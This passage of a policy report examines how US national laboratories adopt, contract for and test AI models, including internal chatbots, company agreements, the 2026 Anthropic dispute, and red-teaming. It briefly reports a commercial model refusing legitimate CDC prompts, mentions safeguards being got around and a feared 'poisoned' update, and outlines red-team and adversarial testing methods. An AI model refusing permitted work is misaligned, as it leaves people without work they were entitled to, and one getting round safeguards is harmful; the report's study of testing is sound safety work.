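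A short test would have been better evidence. PNNL could have shown users ten sample prompts, some containing prohibited data, and asked which ones they were allowed to send. Even a perfect score would not prove that users follow the rules under a deadline. PNNL would need to review real prompts to establish that.

### What Argonne's staff did with Argo

Argonne introduced Argo in the same month that PNNL introduced its chatbot. In the usage records that Wagman and colleagues studied, fewer than 10% of employees used Argo in any month between January and August 2024, but the number of monthly users rose by 174% from February to August. Scientists used it somewhat more than operations staff, who work in areas such as finance, safety and IT. Argonne also offered training. Argonne National Laboratory's *How generative artificial intelligence is changing work at a national laboratory* reports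 that almost 1,600 employees had attended it.

Wagman and colleagues recruited their 66 survey respondents through mailing lists and presentations about language models, so the respondents were keener on the technology than average. Even so, only 29% agreed that language models had become essential to their work. Most used them for text or code that they could easily check, such as emails and reports. Nearly 60% had at least tried using them to summarise literature.

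Some uses were closer to safety work. An operations manager used Argo to find themes in 313 survey responses about a safety incident. Another senior employee was pleased with a report a language model had written from an incident debriefing. A safety specialist with no formal training in software engineering had a model write an application that runs morning checks on instruments. He had a working version in a couple of days and doubted he could have written it himself without a lot of time.

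The instrument application is a good test of PNNL's matrix. The specialist knew the instruments well, which suggests low risk for validity, but he might have missed a mistake in the code. If the code passed a faulty instrument, people could rely on its readings all day. Under PNNL's rules he should probably have contacted the team, but he could have decided in good faith that he understood the subject and did not need to. Review by a colleague who can read the code, or a test with a deliberately faulty instrument, would be a more reliable safeguard than his own rating.

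Wagman and colleagues also sorted the respondents' written answers by the concerns they raised:

| Concern | Respondents (of 66) |
|---|---|
| Reliability, including false answers and invented citations | 29 (44%) |
| Privacy or security | 28 (42%) |
| Relying too much on AI | 14 (21%) |
| Academic publishing | 13 (20%) |
| Loss of jobs | 3 (5%) |

The percentages come from open questions, so people who did not mention a risk may still have worried about it. Another 22 respondents reported no privacy or security concerns at work. Those who worried about overreliance were usually worried about other people and trusted their own judgement. One had seen "very smart researchers" use a chatbot as a search engine to verify information.

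Interviewees agreed that nobody should put classified or personal data into a commercial chatbot, but disagreed about unpublished research. One scientist would never paste in even part of his code, while many others did this routinely. Another reasoned that he would soon publish his non-proprietary work anyway. Several wondered whether giving an unpublished paper to an outside chatbot counted as publishing it, which could bring it under export-control rules. A laboratory can decide this for all its staff. If it leaves the decision to individuals, one scientist may expose a document that a colleague would have protected.

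### Do internal tools keep staff off outside ones?

PNNL's leaders believe that a good internal chatbot draws people away from riskier ones. Kreilmann told FedScoop that the number of people reaching "the more risky endpoints" had dropped, but he gave no figures. The claim is plausible, because a free, approved tool with a capable model removes most reasons to use another. Some of Argonne's staff trusted Argo more than commercial chatbots because it was a private instance behind the laboratory's firewall. In the survey, 12 respondents had no privacy concerns as long as they used a tool the laboratory had designated as secure.

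But PNNL was also training staff and working to reduce risky connections, so the chatbot may not have caused the drop. The laboratory can see only the traffic on its own network and devices. An employee who switched from a work laptop to a personal phone would add to the measured drop, even though the data would be just as exposed.

Argonne's experience shows how the approach can fail. During the study, Argo offered only GPT-3.5 while OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-4. A safety manager said the difference in ability made outside tools attractive, and a senior scientist used ChatGPT instead of Argo, though not with sensitive data. Three survey respondents considered the laboratory's tools safer but preferred the features of commercial ones. Overall, 82% had used ChatGPT and 67% had used Argo, but these figures are weak evidence of whether one tool replaced the other, because ChatGPT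 had been available for longer and people may have used it at home.

Wagman and colleagues had no data on how many employees used commercial chatbots, so they could not measure whether Argo replaced those chatbots. They recommend internal tools to reduce outside use, provided the tools are competitive. The advice is sensible but rests mainly on interviews.

High use of an internal tool does not show whether it reduces the use of outside chatbots. PNNL's 2,000 monthly users might have abandoned outside chatbots, use both, or never have tried AI without the incubator. An internal tool could even increase outside use if it teaches people what chatbots can do but frustrates them with an old model.

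PNNL gave staff access in stages, so it could have tested whether access reduced visits to outside chatbots by comparing staff who had it with those still waiting. The comparison would be fairest if access were given in random order, since otherwise the keenest users would probably sign up early. Argonne could have run a different test when it upgraded Argo to GPT-4 Turbo after the study. If the quality of the model is what matters, visits to ChatGPT should have fallen soon afterwards. Both tests would need only counts of visits, so nobody would have to read prompts, but they would miss use on personal devices unless staff also answered an anonymous survey.

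### Newer services

Argonne's next step supports the view that laboratories find it hard to keep their own chatbots competitive. In August 2025, Ask Sage (2025), a company that sells AI services to government, announced that Argonne had adopted its platform, which offers more than 25 language models, as the preferred tool for the whole laboratory. Ask Sage says that Argonne wanted broader capabilities than its own chatbot had and chose the platform largely for its security features, though a vendor's press release is weak evidence about a customer's motives. In the same announcement, Argonne's chief information officer praised the platform's compliance with federal rules. Argo may still be running alongside the platform, since Argonne National Laboratory's *Energy Security by Argo* presents Argo as the laboratory's secure internal AI. If so, staff need to know which data they can enter into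 each tool.

Idaho National Laboratory has an internal assistant called AiVA. Chris Ritter, who directs scientific computing and AI there, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE National Labs Launch New AI Tools for Operational Efficiency* that staff adopted it without promotion, but he gave no usage figures. He also said that employees and Amazon Web Services, a supplier, were pushing the laboratory to adopt newer models faster. Staff demand is a good reason to update a tool, since staff may otherwise turn to other tools, but supplier pressure is a worse reason because the supplier gains from more use whether or not the laboratory has finished testing.

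Livermore has made Anthropic's Claude available to as many as 10,000 staff, FedScoop reported, and has piloted xAI's Grok since June 2025, according to FedScoop's *An Energy Department-run national lab is piloting xAI’s Grok*. With Amazon, it also built a tool for the National Ignition Facility, its giant fusion laser. The tool searches more than 22 years of experiment data and problem logs and produces a decision tree that helps staff diagnose faults. A tool with one job is easier to test than a general chatbot, because engineers can give it old faults with known causes and count how often it identifies the cause. GovCIO Media & Research reports no results from such tests.

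Oak Ridge and Livermore scientists also use a service at Argonne that runs AI models on the laboratory's own supercomputers. MeriTalk's *DOE’s Argonne Lab Debuts AI Inference Service for Researchers* lists eight other DOE laboratories whose researchers use it. The service offers openly available models from Google, Meta and OpenAI, as well as Argonne's own AuroraGPT. Because Argonne hosts the models, researchers can use them without sending prompts to the companies that made them. Argonne also says its models are more stable than commercial ones, which companies can change without notice. Stability matters for both safety and science because tests of one version may not apply to the next.

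Sharing the service requires Argonne and Oak Ridge to agree on what data Oak Ridge researchers may send to Argonne's computers, because those researchers still have to follow Oak Ridge's rules.

The amount of use also makes PNNL's kind of self-assessment impractical for individual tasks. Dozens of users ran millions of tasks in the service's early deployment, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, which operates it. That is tens of thousands of tasks per user, far too many to type or compare with a risk matrix, so programs must have sent most of them. A scientist can still assess a program before starting it, but once it is running, only automatic limits on its data, spending and tool access will act quickly enough to stop a mistake from repeating thousands of times.

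## Agreements between laboratories and AI companies

Companies own most of the AI models that laboratory staff use, so a laboratory's control over a model depends partly on its agreement with the company. The agreement settles who pays, who can see the laboratory's data, who owns the results and how either side can leave. Laboratories mainly use four legal forms of agreement, and not all of them can bind a company.

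### The four legal forms

A memorandum of understanding records what two parties hope to do together. It usually involves no money and gives neither party rights to the other's data or inventions. The 2021 agreements behind Livermore's incubator took this form.

A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a binding contract for joint research. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and computing time but cannot pay the partner, while the partner can contribute money too. The parties can keep commercially valuable results from the public for up to five years. This protects the company's investment but could delay news of a flaw in a model that other laboratories use.

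A company can also pay a laboratory to do work for it under what DOE calls a Strategic Partnership Project. DOE must approve the project, and the laboratory may not compete directly with private American firms.

In an ordinary purchase, the laboratory pays for a product such as a chatbot subscription. OMB's 2025 instructions on buying AI require agencies to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent. But DOE's procurement regulation does not treat purchases by the contractor that runs a laboratory as federal procurements, so the contractor may have to negotiate that protection itself.

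| Form | Who pays | Who owns results | Who sees the data | Do safety terms bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | Each side pays its own costs | Left to a later agreement | Nobody gains access through the memorandum alone | Usually not |
| CRADA | Both contribute, but the laboratory gives no cash | Usually the side whose staff made the invention; the government keeps a licence | Both, within agreed limits | Yes, if the contract includes them |
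| Work for a sponsor | The sponsor pays the full cost | Often the sponsor; the government usually keeps a licence | The laboratory and the sponsor | Yes, if the contract includes them |
| Purchase | The laboratory | The company keeps the model; the terms of sale cover the output | Depends on the terms and on where the model runs | Yes, including the seller's limits on use |

A binding safety term is useful only if someone can check compliance. A lawsuit between the AI company Anthropic and the government illustrates this problem, although it concerned the Pentagon and not a laboratory. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon's terms for using Anthropic's Claude models prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called these terms "a purely contractual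 limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used its models.

A laboratory that keeps its prompts private protects its data but creates the same difficulty for its supplier. Only the laboratory can then check that its staff respect the supplier's limits.

### OpenAI's models on Venado

In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers there and at Livermore and Sandia. Microsoft was also involved, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI presented the deal as part of its effort to work with the Trump administration.

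Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network later that year. By August the machine was running OpenAI's o3 model for national security research, according to announcements by Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) and NNSA (2025).

Running the model on the laboratory's own computer should keep classified prompts away from OpenAI's servers. But Los Alamos then holds a copy of the model's weights, which a thief could use to run the model elsewhere, so a breach could harm OpenAI as well as the laboratory. Updates are also harder, because someone must bring each new version into the classified network and the laboratory must repeat its tests. OpenAI has released several newer models since o3, and it is unclear which model Venado runs now.

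In the most relevant public safety commitment, OpenAI said it would review nuclear security uses carefully and selectively, and that its researchers with security clearances would advise on AI safety. This is more than an ordinary software supplier offers. But the parties have not published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI can refuse a use, or what happens if Los Alamos disagrees with the researchers' advice.

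The price, the rules on publishing results and the terms for ending the agreement are also not public. Some secrecy is reasonable at a weapons laboratory, because a list of permitted uses could reveal what its scientists are working on. It is harder to justify withholding the notice period or a general rule on whether scientists may publish the model's error rates.

### Claude at Livermore

In July 2025, Livermore extended Claude for Enterprise, a commercial subscription, from a pilot to the whole laboratory. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* lists nuclear deterrence, energy and materials science among the fields that Claude would support. Research on deterrence includes a lot of unclassified work, so its inclusion doesn't mean that staff may give Claude classified documents. The parties have not published this contract either, but the subscription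 is probably closest to an ordinary purchase.

Claude was authorised in June 2025 to handle the government's most sensitive unclassified data in the cloud, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. It is unclear whether that authorisation covers the version Livermore bought.

A commercial model can also refuse legitimate work. In 2025, the general version of Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this. Livermore's scientists could easily have the same problem because they study explosives, pathogens and nuclear materials.

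Anthropic also makes Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users. Its monitoring system gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. This prevents false alarms from stopping an experiment, but it also removes a barrier to misuse by an insider unless the customer reads the scores and acts on them.

Price can also tie a laboratory to a supplier. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of government* announced a one-year package for the whole federal government, with technical support included. Livermore had expanded its subscription a month earlier, so it probably bought on other terms. A temporary offer lets a customer try a model cheaply, but staff may have built programs and habits around it by the time the offer ends, which weakens the customer's bargaining position when the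 price goes up.

### The Genesis agreements

In December 2025, DOE announced collaboration agreements for the Genesis Mission with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. At least some of the agreements, including OpenAI's, are memoranda of understanding. Anthropic wrote that it "aspires to expand existing arrangements" with DOE and referred to "potential future arrangements", which suggests firm commitments were still to come.

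The 24 agreements therefore show interest more than obligation, because a company could sign a memorandum and contribute nothing without breaking its terms. The memoranda may still have been useful, because they let DOE start negotiating with many companies before anyone had settled who would own an invention.

The executive order behind the mission directs the Secretary of Energy to settle such questions. Its clauses on partners require the Secretary to:

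- write standard partnership agreements, including agreements on the use of data and the sharing of models
- set clear policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialisation, including for inventions that come from AI-directed experiments
- apply uniform and strict rules on cybersecurity and data access to partners from outside the government, covering classification, privacy and export control
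- vet and authorise users and collaborators to the highest standards

The order does not itself assign ownership. If a company's model proposes a new alloy, a robot at Berkeley makes it and a laboratory scientist recognises that it is useful, then the company, the laboratory's contractor and the scientist might all claim some credit. American patent law recognises only people as inventors, so the alloy may not be patentable if no person contributed enough to its invention. A standard agreement could at least specify who may use the alloy and who may keep the data.

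The security clauses are stronger than the ownership clause because they specify what the rules must cover. However, they apply to people and data and do not require anyone to test a partner's model for wrong or dangerous answers. The order only instructs DOE to write these rules, and a company becomes bound by them when it signs an agreement that contains them.

In February 2026, DOE added a consortium of companies, universities and laboratories. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes it as a single point of access to members and their resources. The consortium matches partners, promotes funding calls, executes agreements and tracks projects. TechWerx, an intermediary run by the non-profit RTI International, administers it.

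Members can join working groups on model development and validation, data standards, computing, and robotics. Companies know a lot about testing their own models, so it makes sense to include them in the group on validation, but a company could press for tests that its model already passes. DOE could reduce this risk by letting companies advise on tests while laboratory staff choose the final ones and keep some questions secret. The announcement does not specify who makes the final decision or include any terms on security or data.

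The consortium also helps members prepare joint bids for funding. The Department of Energy (DOE) reported that one $293 million funding call in March 2026 drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. With so many applicants, help finding a partner is valuable, and DOE would need to show that members get no unfair advantage in funding decisions.

### What each side gains

Laboratories gain access to models they could not easily build themselves. They also get engineering support and, under Genesis, computing time. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, points out that the executive order directs DOE to identify computing resources, including those of industry partners, instead of buying new ones. If Lockwood is right, DOE needs the companies' computing resources as well as their models.

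Companies gain revenue, prestige and advice from scientists who know how to check results in difficult fields. They may also want data. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, a blog post from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, explains that developers are running short of high-quality text from the internet, while the laboratories hold decades of scientific records. The laboratories' supercomputers can also simulate nuclear reactions and the decay of materials in detail that few others can match. Congress provided $150 million in 2025 for work with industry on scientific AI models, partly to turn such scientific records into training data.

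The terms on data use are especially important because once a company has trained a model on a laboratory's simulations, the laboratory cannot take that knowledge back. A contract can forbid such training, or allow it in return for free access to the improved model. The Genesis partners have not made public which of these terms they agreed to, if either.

### A larger target for cyberattack

CSIS argues in a post that partnerships give attackers more ways in. Weapons laboratories keep their classified systems on closed networks, but much of their data preparation, model training and work with companies happens on less restricted ones. As laboratories become harder to break into, attackers have more reason to go after a partner that has weaker security and holds some of the same data. The post cites Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, which used stolen API keys (codes that let one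 program use another) and compromised cloud accounts to collect data from valuable targets.

A second argument is that if hackers broke into a system that held both a company's model and nuclear research, government officials might mistake commercial theft for an attempt to probe the nuclear arsenal and retaliate more harshly. This possibility might deter some attackers. The argument is plausible, but the post gives no example of this happening.

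The first argument has better evidence, although Silk Typhoon's methods work against any organisation that uses cloud services and the post does not report a theft of laboratory data through an AI partner. The risk also depends on the arrangement. Venado's closed network removes the most obvious route through a supplier's cloud, while a scientific database shared with hundreds of institutions would create many new routes. CSIS recommends strict identity checks for the planned American Science Cloud, a system for sharing scientific data, and wants the most sensitive data to stay inside the laboratories. The executive order's clauses on vetting and cybersecurity have similar aims, but no public audit results show how well partners comply.

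A closed network does not protect a laboratory from a model that is faulty or compromised when it arrives. In the Anthropic lawsuit, the government argued that the company might supply a "poisoned" update. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that it would. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. This concession helped Anthropic, but it means that laboratories have the same reason to worry about every supplier. At the Pentagon, cloud providers and the department test each new Claude model before use, and Anthropic doesn't supervise the tests. A laboratory needs similar tests, though these can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

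### The 2026 dispute over Anthropic

Dependence on suppliers became a practical problem on 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon also declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it more typically gives to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

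Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) named Livermore and Berkeley Lab among the places that used Claude. Trump had allowed a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's AI, but within days the NNSA told its teams to "pause work" that it funded wherever that work used the technology. It also sent the company stop-work orders. An NNSA spokesperson said DOE was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the technology, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026).

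The pause was faster than a new DOE directive, which takes months to reach a laboratory's contract. The NNSA could act through funding instead because it pays for most of the work at the weapons laboratories. The same method could stop the use of a dangerous model, although this instruction was not a response to a known fault in Claude.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had forbidden any firm that does business with the military to have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Many laboratories do some work for the Pentagon, so the ban could have barred their operating contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic. Buntz (2026), in *Can your lab still use Claude?*, reported that federally funded laboratories did not at first know whether continuing to use Claude would put their government work at risk. Anthropic took the much narrower view that the label applied only to the use of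 Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei apologises for internal memo criticising Trump*.

The courts have since divided the question:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 March | A federal judge in California blocks the ban and the label for the time being |
| April | Federal workers who had lost access to Claude for Government learn that they can log in again |
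| 27 August | The same judge rules for Anthropic on most of its claims and finds DOE's order to stop using its products unlawful |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the Pentagon's label in a related case, with one judge dissenting |

Swift (2026) reported in *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* that the April notices went to federal workers. Most laboratory staff work for contractors, and it is unclear whether or when Livermore and Berkeley switched Claude off and on again.

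In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026), but that ruling does not by itself restore DOE's ban. The August judgment against DOE concerned the President's order to all agencies, which the judge found to be retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The appeals ruling could still prevent laboratories from using Claude on Pentagon-funded projects. DOE also remains free to change suppliers for lawful reasons, such as price or quality.

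### How dependent are the laboratories?

A second interruption in 2026, unrelated to the Pentagon's contract, began on 12 June, when the Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said this forced it to take both models offline for everyone. The block lasted almost three weeks, after which Mythos 5 returned only for organisations the government had approved, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). At about the same time, OpenAI was limiting the release of a new model at the administration's request, so switching companies would not necessarily have solved the problem.

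Losing access to an AI model for three weeks would disrupt a long experiment that uses it at every step much more than it would someone writing reports with a chatbot. A replacement may behave differently, making the earlier and later results hard to compare. Laboratories also employ many foreign scientists, so even a restriction that applied only to them could leave part of a research team without access.

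Laboratories can reduce their dependence on any one company by using several suppliers, as Livermore and Argonne already do. In one example from the lawsuit, a contractor that served the Food and Drug Administration quickly replaced Claude with a competing model. But work that staff have already done with a model can be harder to deal with. Trade associations told the court that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained Claude's work. A laboratory with thousands of lines of Claude-written code would have faced the same uncertainty.

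A laboratory is better protected against a supplier suddenly withdrawing a model if it runs the model on its own computers. The supplier cannot switch off a copy on a closed network, although the laboratory could still lose its legal right to use it. Openly available models, like those on Argonne's inference service, also carry less of this risk, but they may be less capable than the best commercial ones. A sensible compromise would be to keep an open model ready as a backup and test important programs on it before an emergency.

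### Testing a company whose products the laboratory buys

Laboratories also help companies assess how dangerous or capable their models are, which can create a conflict of interest. Anthropic lists both building a nuclear risk classifier with the NNSA and introducing Claude at Livermore, an NNSA laboratory, as past projects with DOE. Los Alamos National Laboratory worked with OpenAI on AI safety and assessed the reasoning of the company's o1 model before the Venado agreement.

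A laboratory's relationship with an AI company can affect its tests of the company's models even if nobody is dishonest. A laboratory that has just given a model to 10,000 people would be embarrassed to find a serious fault in it. Its managers may also want early access to the company's next model, and its testers may use the current one every day. A company can make access depend on good relations without asking for a favourable result.

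A laboratory that tests a model it uses still has a strong reason to find faults that could harm its own work, and it may understand the model better than an outsider would. Laboratory employees do not usually earn more when a supplier sells more subscriptions. Few other organizations could test for nuclear weapons risks, because most of the necessary knowledge is classified. There is no public evidence that a laboratory has softened a test to please a supplier.

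DOE's operating contracts include rules on conflicts of interest, but these deal mainly with the financial interests of contractors and their staff. They are less suited to cases where a laboratory tests a model it wants to keep using. The obvious safeguard is to give buyers and testers separate managers and budgets. DOE could also have one laboratory test the models that another buys, and require every test report to disclose what the laboratory buys from the company. Livermore and Los Alamos may already separate these roles internally, but neither has published such an arrangement for its work with Anthropic or OpenAI.

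## Laboratories as testers of AI models

AI companies ask national laboratories to help test their models because the laboratories employ specialists, many with security clearances, who can judge whether an answer is dangerous. A company can check whether its chatbot writes faulty code, but it usually can't tell whether an answer about nuclear weapons would help someone build one, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. In biology and chemistry most of the knowledge is public, but judging an answer still takes people with hands-on experience who can tell a usable instruction from one that only sounds right. Companies seek this help even though some of the laboratories are also their customers.

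### How a test works

The details depend on the subject and on how secret it is, but a test generally has five steps:

1. The company gives the testers access to the model, through an account or as a copy on a closed network.
2. Specialists write the questions and decide in advance what would make an answer dangerous.
3. The testers put the questions to the model and grade its answers. They may also red-team it, which means trying to get harmful answers out of it as an adversary would.
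4. The testers report to the company, leaving out anything its staff have no clearance to see.
5. The company decides what to change, and often what to tell the public.

Testers learn little about a model's knowledge if it refuses every question. Developers therefore often give federal testers versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to EIN Presswire's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

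Grading is harder than marking an exam, because a correct answer that anyone could find in a textbook adds little danger. Testers are more interested in uplift, the improvement in a person's chance of success that comes from using the model:

$$U = P(\text{success with the model}) - P(\text{success without it})$$

If 30% of people can complete a task using ordinary internet searches and 45% can when they also have a chatbot, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Measuring uplift takes volunteers, a comparison group and sometimes months of laboratory work, and the company may have replaced the model by the time the study ends. Written questions are cheaper, and testers can repeat them for each new version, but they only test what the model knows.

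Neither method is well suited to AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Sayash Kapoor, who has studied how to evaluate agents, says a tester has to examine every step, because an agent may book a flight correctly but still make a serious mistake in the process (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story in La Nación).

Reporting test results to the company is particularly difficult in nuclear work. A tester who explains exactly why an answer is dangerous may reveal classified information, but if the tester says only that the model failed, the company's engineers will not know what to fix.

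### The NNSA and Anthropic's nuclear classifier

The NNSA and Anthropic partly solved this problem by having NNSA staff red-team Claude models in a secure environment for a year. They began working together in April 2024. Firstpost reported that the project was originally due to end in February 2025 and would include an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The NNSA used this work to draw up a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may concern weapons development rather than energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic then used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

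Testing the classifier raised a second problem of secrecy, because Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations and the NNSA had to protect classified information. They used synthetic data instead. Starting from examples that the NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated more than 300 test prompts, some concerning and some harmless, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier labelled them correctly, and Anthropic revised the classifier and repeated the process. In August 2025 it published these preliminary results:

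| Measure | Result on synthetic prompts |
|---|---|
| Concerning prompts that the classifier detected | 94.8% |
| Concerning prompts that it missed | 5.2% |
| Harmless prompts that it wrongly flagged | 0% |
| All prompts that it labelled correctly | 96.2% |

The false-alarm rate of zero is less impressive than it looks. Anthropic does not give the number of harmless prompts, but the other figures allow an estimate. If $p$ is the share of concerning prompts in the test, then

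$$0.948p + (1-p) = 0.962,$$

so $p$ is about 0.73. In a test of 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been harmless. With no errors in 80 attempts, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4%, at the usual 95% level of confidence, and that assumes real conversations resemble the synthetic ones.

A false-positive rate of even 1% would matter, because few people who discuss nuclear physics want to build a bomb. Suppose one nuclear conversation in 1,000 is concerning. Out of 100,000 conversations, the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 concerning ones and wrongly flag 999 others, so more than nine in ten of its flags would be false.

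The classifier raised false alarms once Anthropic used it on real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. Combining the two tools is sensible, but Anthropic has published no detection or false-alarm rate for real traffic.

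Anthropic also reports an accidental blind test. Some of its red-teamers, who did not know that the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts, and the classifier flagged them. This is better evidence than the synthetic test because the red-teamers did not write the prompts to test the classifier. But Anthropic does not say how many prompts they sent, and someone building a real weapon would presumably try harder than a tester to hide their intent.

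The classifier can also recognise only the kinds of danger that the NNSA was willing to describe in a list it could share. When Anthropic announced the classifier, it covered only part of Claude's traffic, an amount that Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described as limited.

Even so, the classifier is the clearest case of a laboratory test changing a product. The NNSA's testers produced the list of indicators that Anthropic used to build the classifier, which it then deployed. It is not known whether the classifier has stopped anyone from getting dangerous help. Anthropic's account also leaves out what the testers found in Claude's own answers, so outsiders can't judge how large the original risk was.

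Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. It is unclear whether any have, or whether Anthropic's own partnership with the NNSA continued after March 2026, when the agency sent Anthropic stop-work orders during the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

### AI help in a Los Alamos biology laboratory

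In a project announced in July 2024, Los Alamos and OpenAI tried to measure uplift directly by observing people at a laboratory bench. OpenAI explained that its earlier work had used written answers from GPT-4, and that describing a laboratory technique is much easier than performing it correctly on real samples. Its newer model, GPT-4o, could also take in speech and images, so a beginner could point a camera at equipment and ask what was wrong.

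The original descriptions differ on who would take part. Los Alamos National Laboratory's plan referred to experts who would perform and troubleshoot a safe procedure. Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024) described a first experiment with people who might have no skill in molecular biology. This affects how to interpret the result, since experts might gain little from a chatbot that helps beginners a great deal.

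A year later, the laboratory described only non-expert participants. With guidance from AI, they learned to engineer *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium, to produce insulin, and then to purify the insulin, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025). The task was a proxy, harmless work that needs some of the same skills as dangerous work. The laboratory's human-subjects review board approved the study, and all participants gave informed consent. Few other AI tests come under this traditional kind of review board.

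Los Alamos concluded that AI can improve novices' ability to carry out complex biological experiments, for good or bad purposes. But its summary includes no figures, such as how many people took part, how many succeeded or how they compared with people who had no AI. The 2024 plan was to measure the gain in task completion and accuracy, and it is unclear whether the laboratory has published those measurements in a full paper.

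The conclusion is weak without results from beginners who did not use the AI, because the summary is compatible with either of two outcomes. Motivated beginners might have made insulin with just a good written protocol and a few videos, in which case the uplift from the AI would be small. Or most of them might have failed without the AI, which would be a serious warning.

Secrecy is harder to justify here than in the nuclear case, because producing insulin in bacteria is an established technique. Los Alamos could probably publish success rates without helping anyone do harm, although a detailed account of which kinds of AI advice helped most might be more sensitive.

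One strength of the arrangement was that Los Alamos paid for the study from its own research fund rather than with OpenAI's money, although it still relied on OpenAI for the models and for information about how they worked. The laboratory hoped the results would help companies build safer systems, but neither partner has identified a change that OpenAI made because of them.

### Testing whether attackers can make a model fail

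In April 2026, Livermore and DOE's cybersecurity office introduced the Mjölnir AI Testbed, a platform for testing AI models that electricity companies might use to run the grid. The danger is that an attacker could manipulate one of these models or extract confidential data from it.

Users of the AI cybersecurity testbed from CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory upload a model, run simulated attacks against it and see how far its performance falls. The testbed measures how likely the model is to behave wrongly or unsafely, expose sensitive data, or perform worse when part of a system fails (Edwards, 2026, *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed*). DOE intends it for utilities, grid operators, equipment vendors, AI developers and laboratories.

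Because every model can be tested against the same attacks, users can compare them directly. Suppose a utility is choosing between two models that forecast electricity demand. The first is slightly more accurate on ordinary days, but its forecasts become useless when someone tampers with a few of the readings. The utility could reasonably choose the second, but it would not know to do so from the vendors' accuracy figures alone.

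This gives Mjölnir influence that the nuclear tests lack, because a customer can refuse to buy a model that does badly. But using the testbed is voluntary, and customers need a copy of the model to upload, which a utility that only rents access to a chatbot over the internet would not normally have. The results also cover only the attacks that the platform contains, so a good score could make a utility too confident about new attacks. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* includes no test results or examples of a utility rejecting a model.

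Oak Ridge National Laboratory has studied similar weaknesses at its Center for AI Security Research since 2023. Its subjects include attacks on AI used for cybersecurity and nuclear nonproliferation, and its first partners included the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security. The centre studies types of vulnerability more than it inspects particular products, so its findings could improve many models, but it would be difficult to trace a change in any one of them to Oak Ridge. It is unclear how many commercial models the centre has tested.

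### The federal testing centre and its taskforce

The main federal body for testing companies' AI models is part of NIST, the standards agency in the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

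DOE takes part through a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which the centre set up in November 2024 and chairs. The founding members included DOE and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to jointly develop new tests, assess risks and carry out red-teaming. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

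The taskforce is useful because no agency has all the necessary knowledge. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's current mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations and concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. The centre coordinates with DOE and other agencies on methods and tests. Its examples of risks do not include nuclear weapons, on which the NNSA has its own experts.

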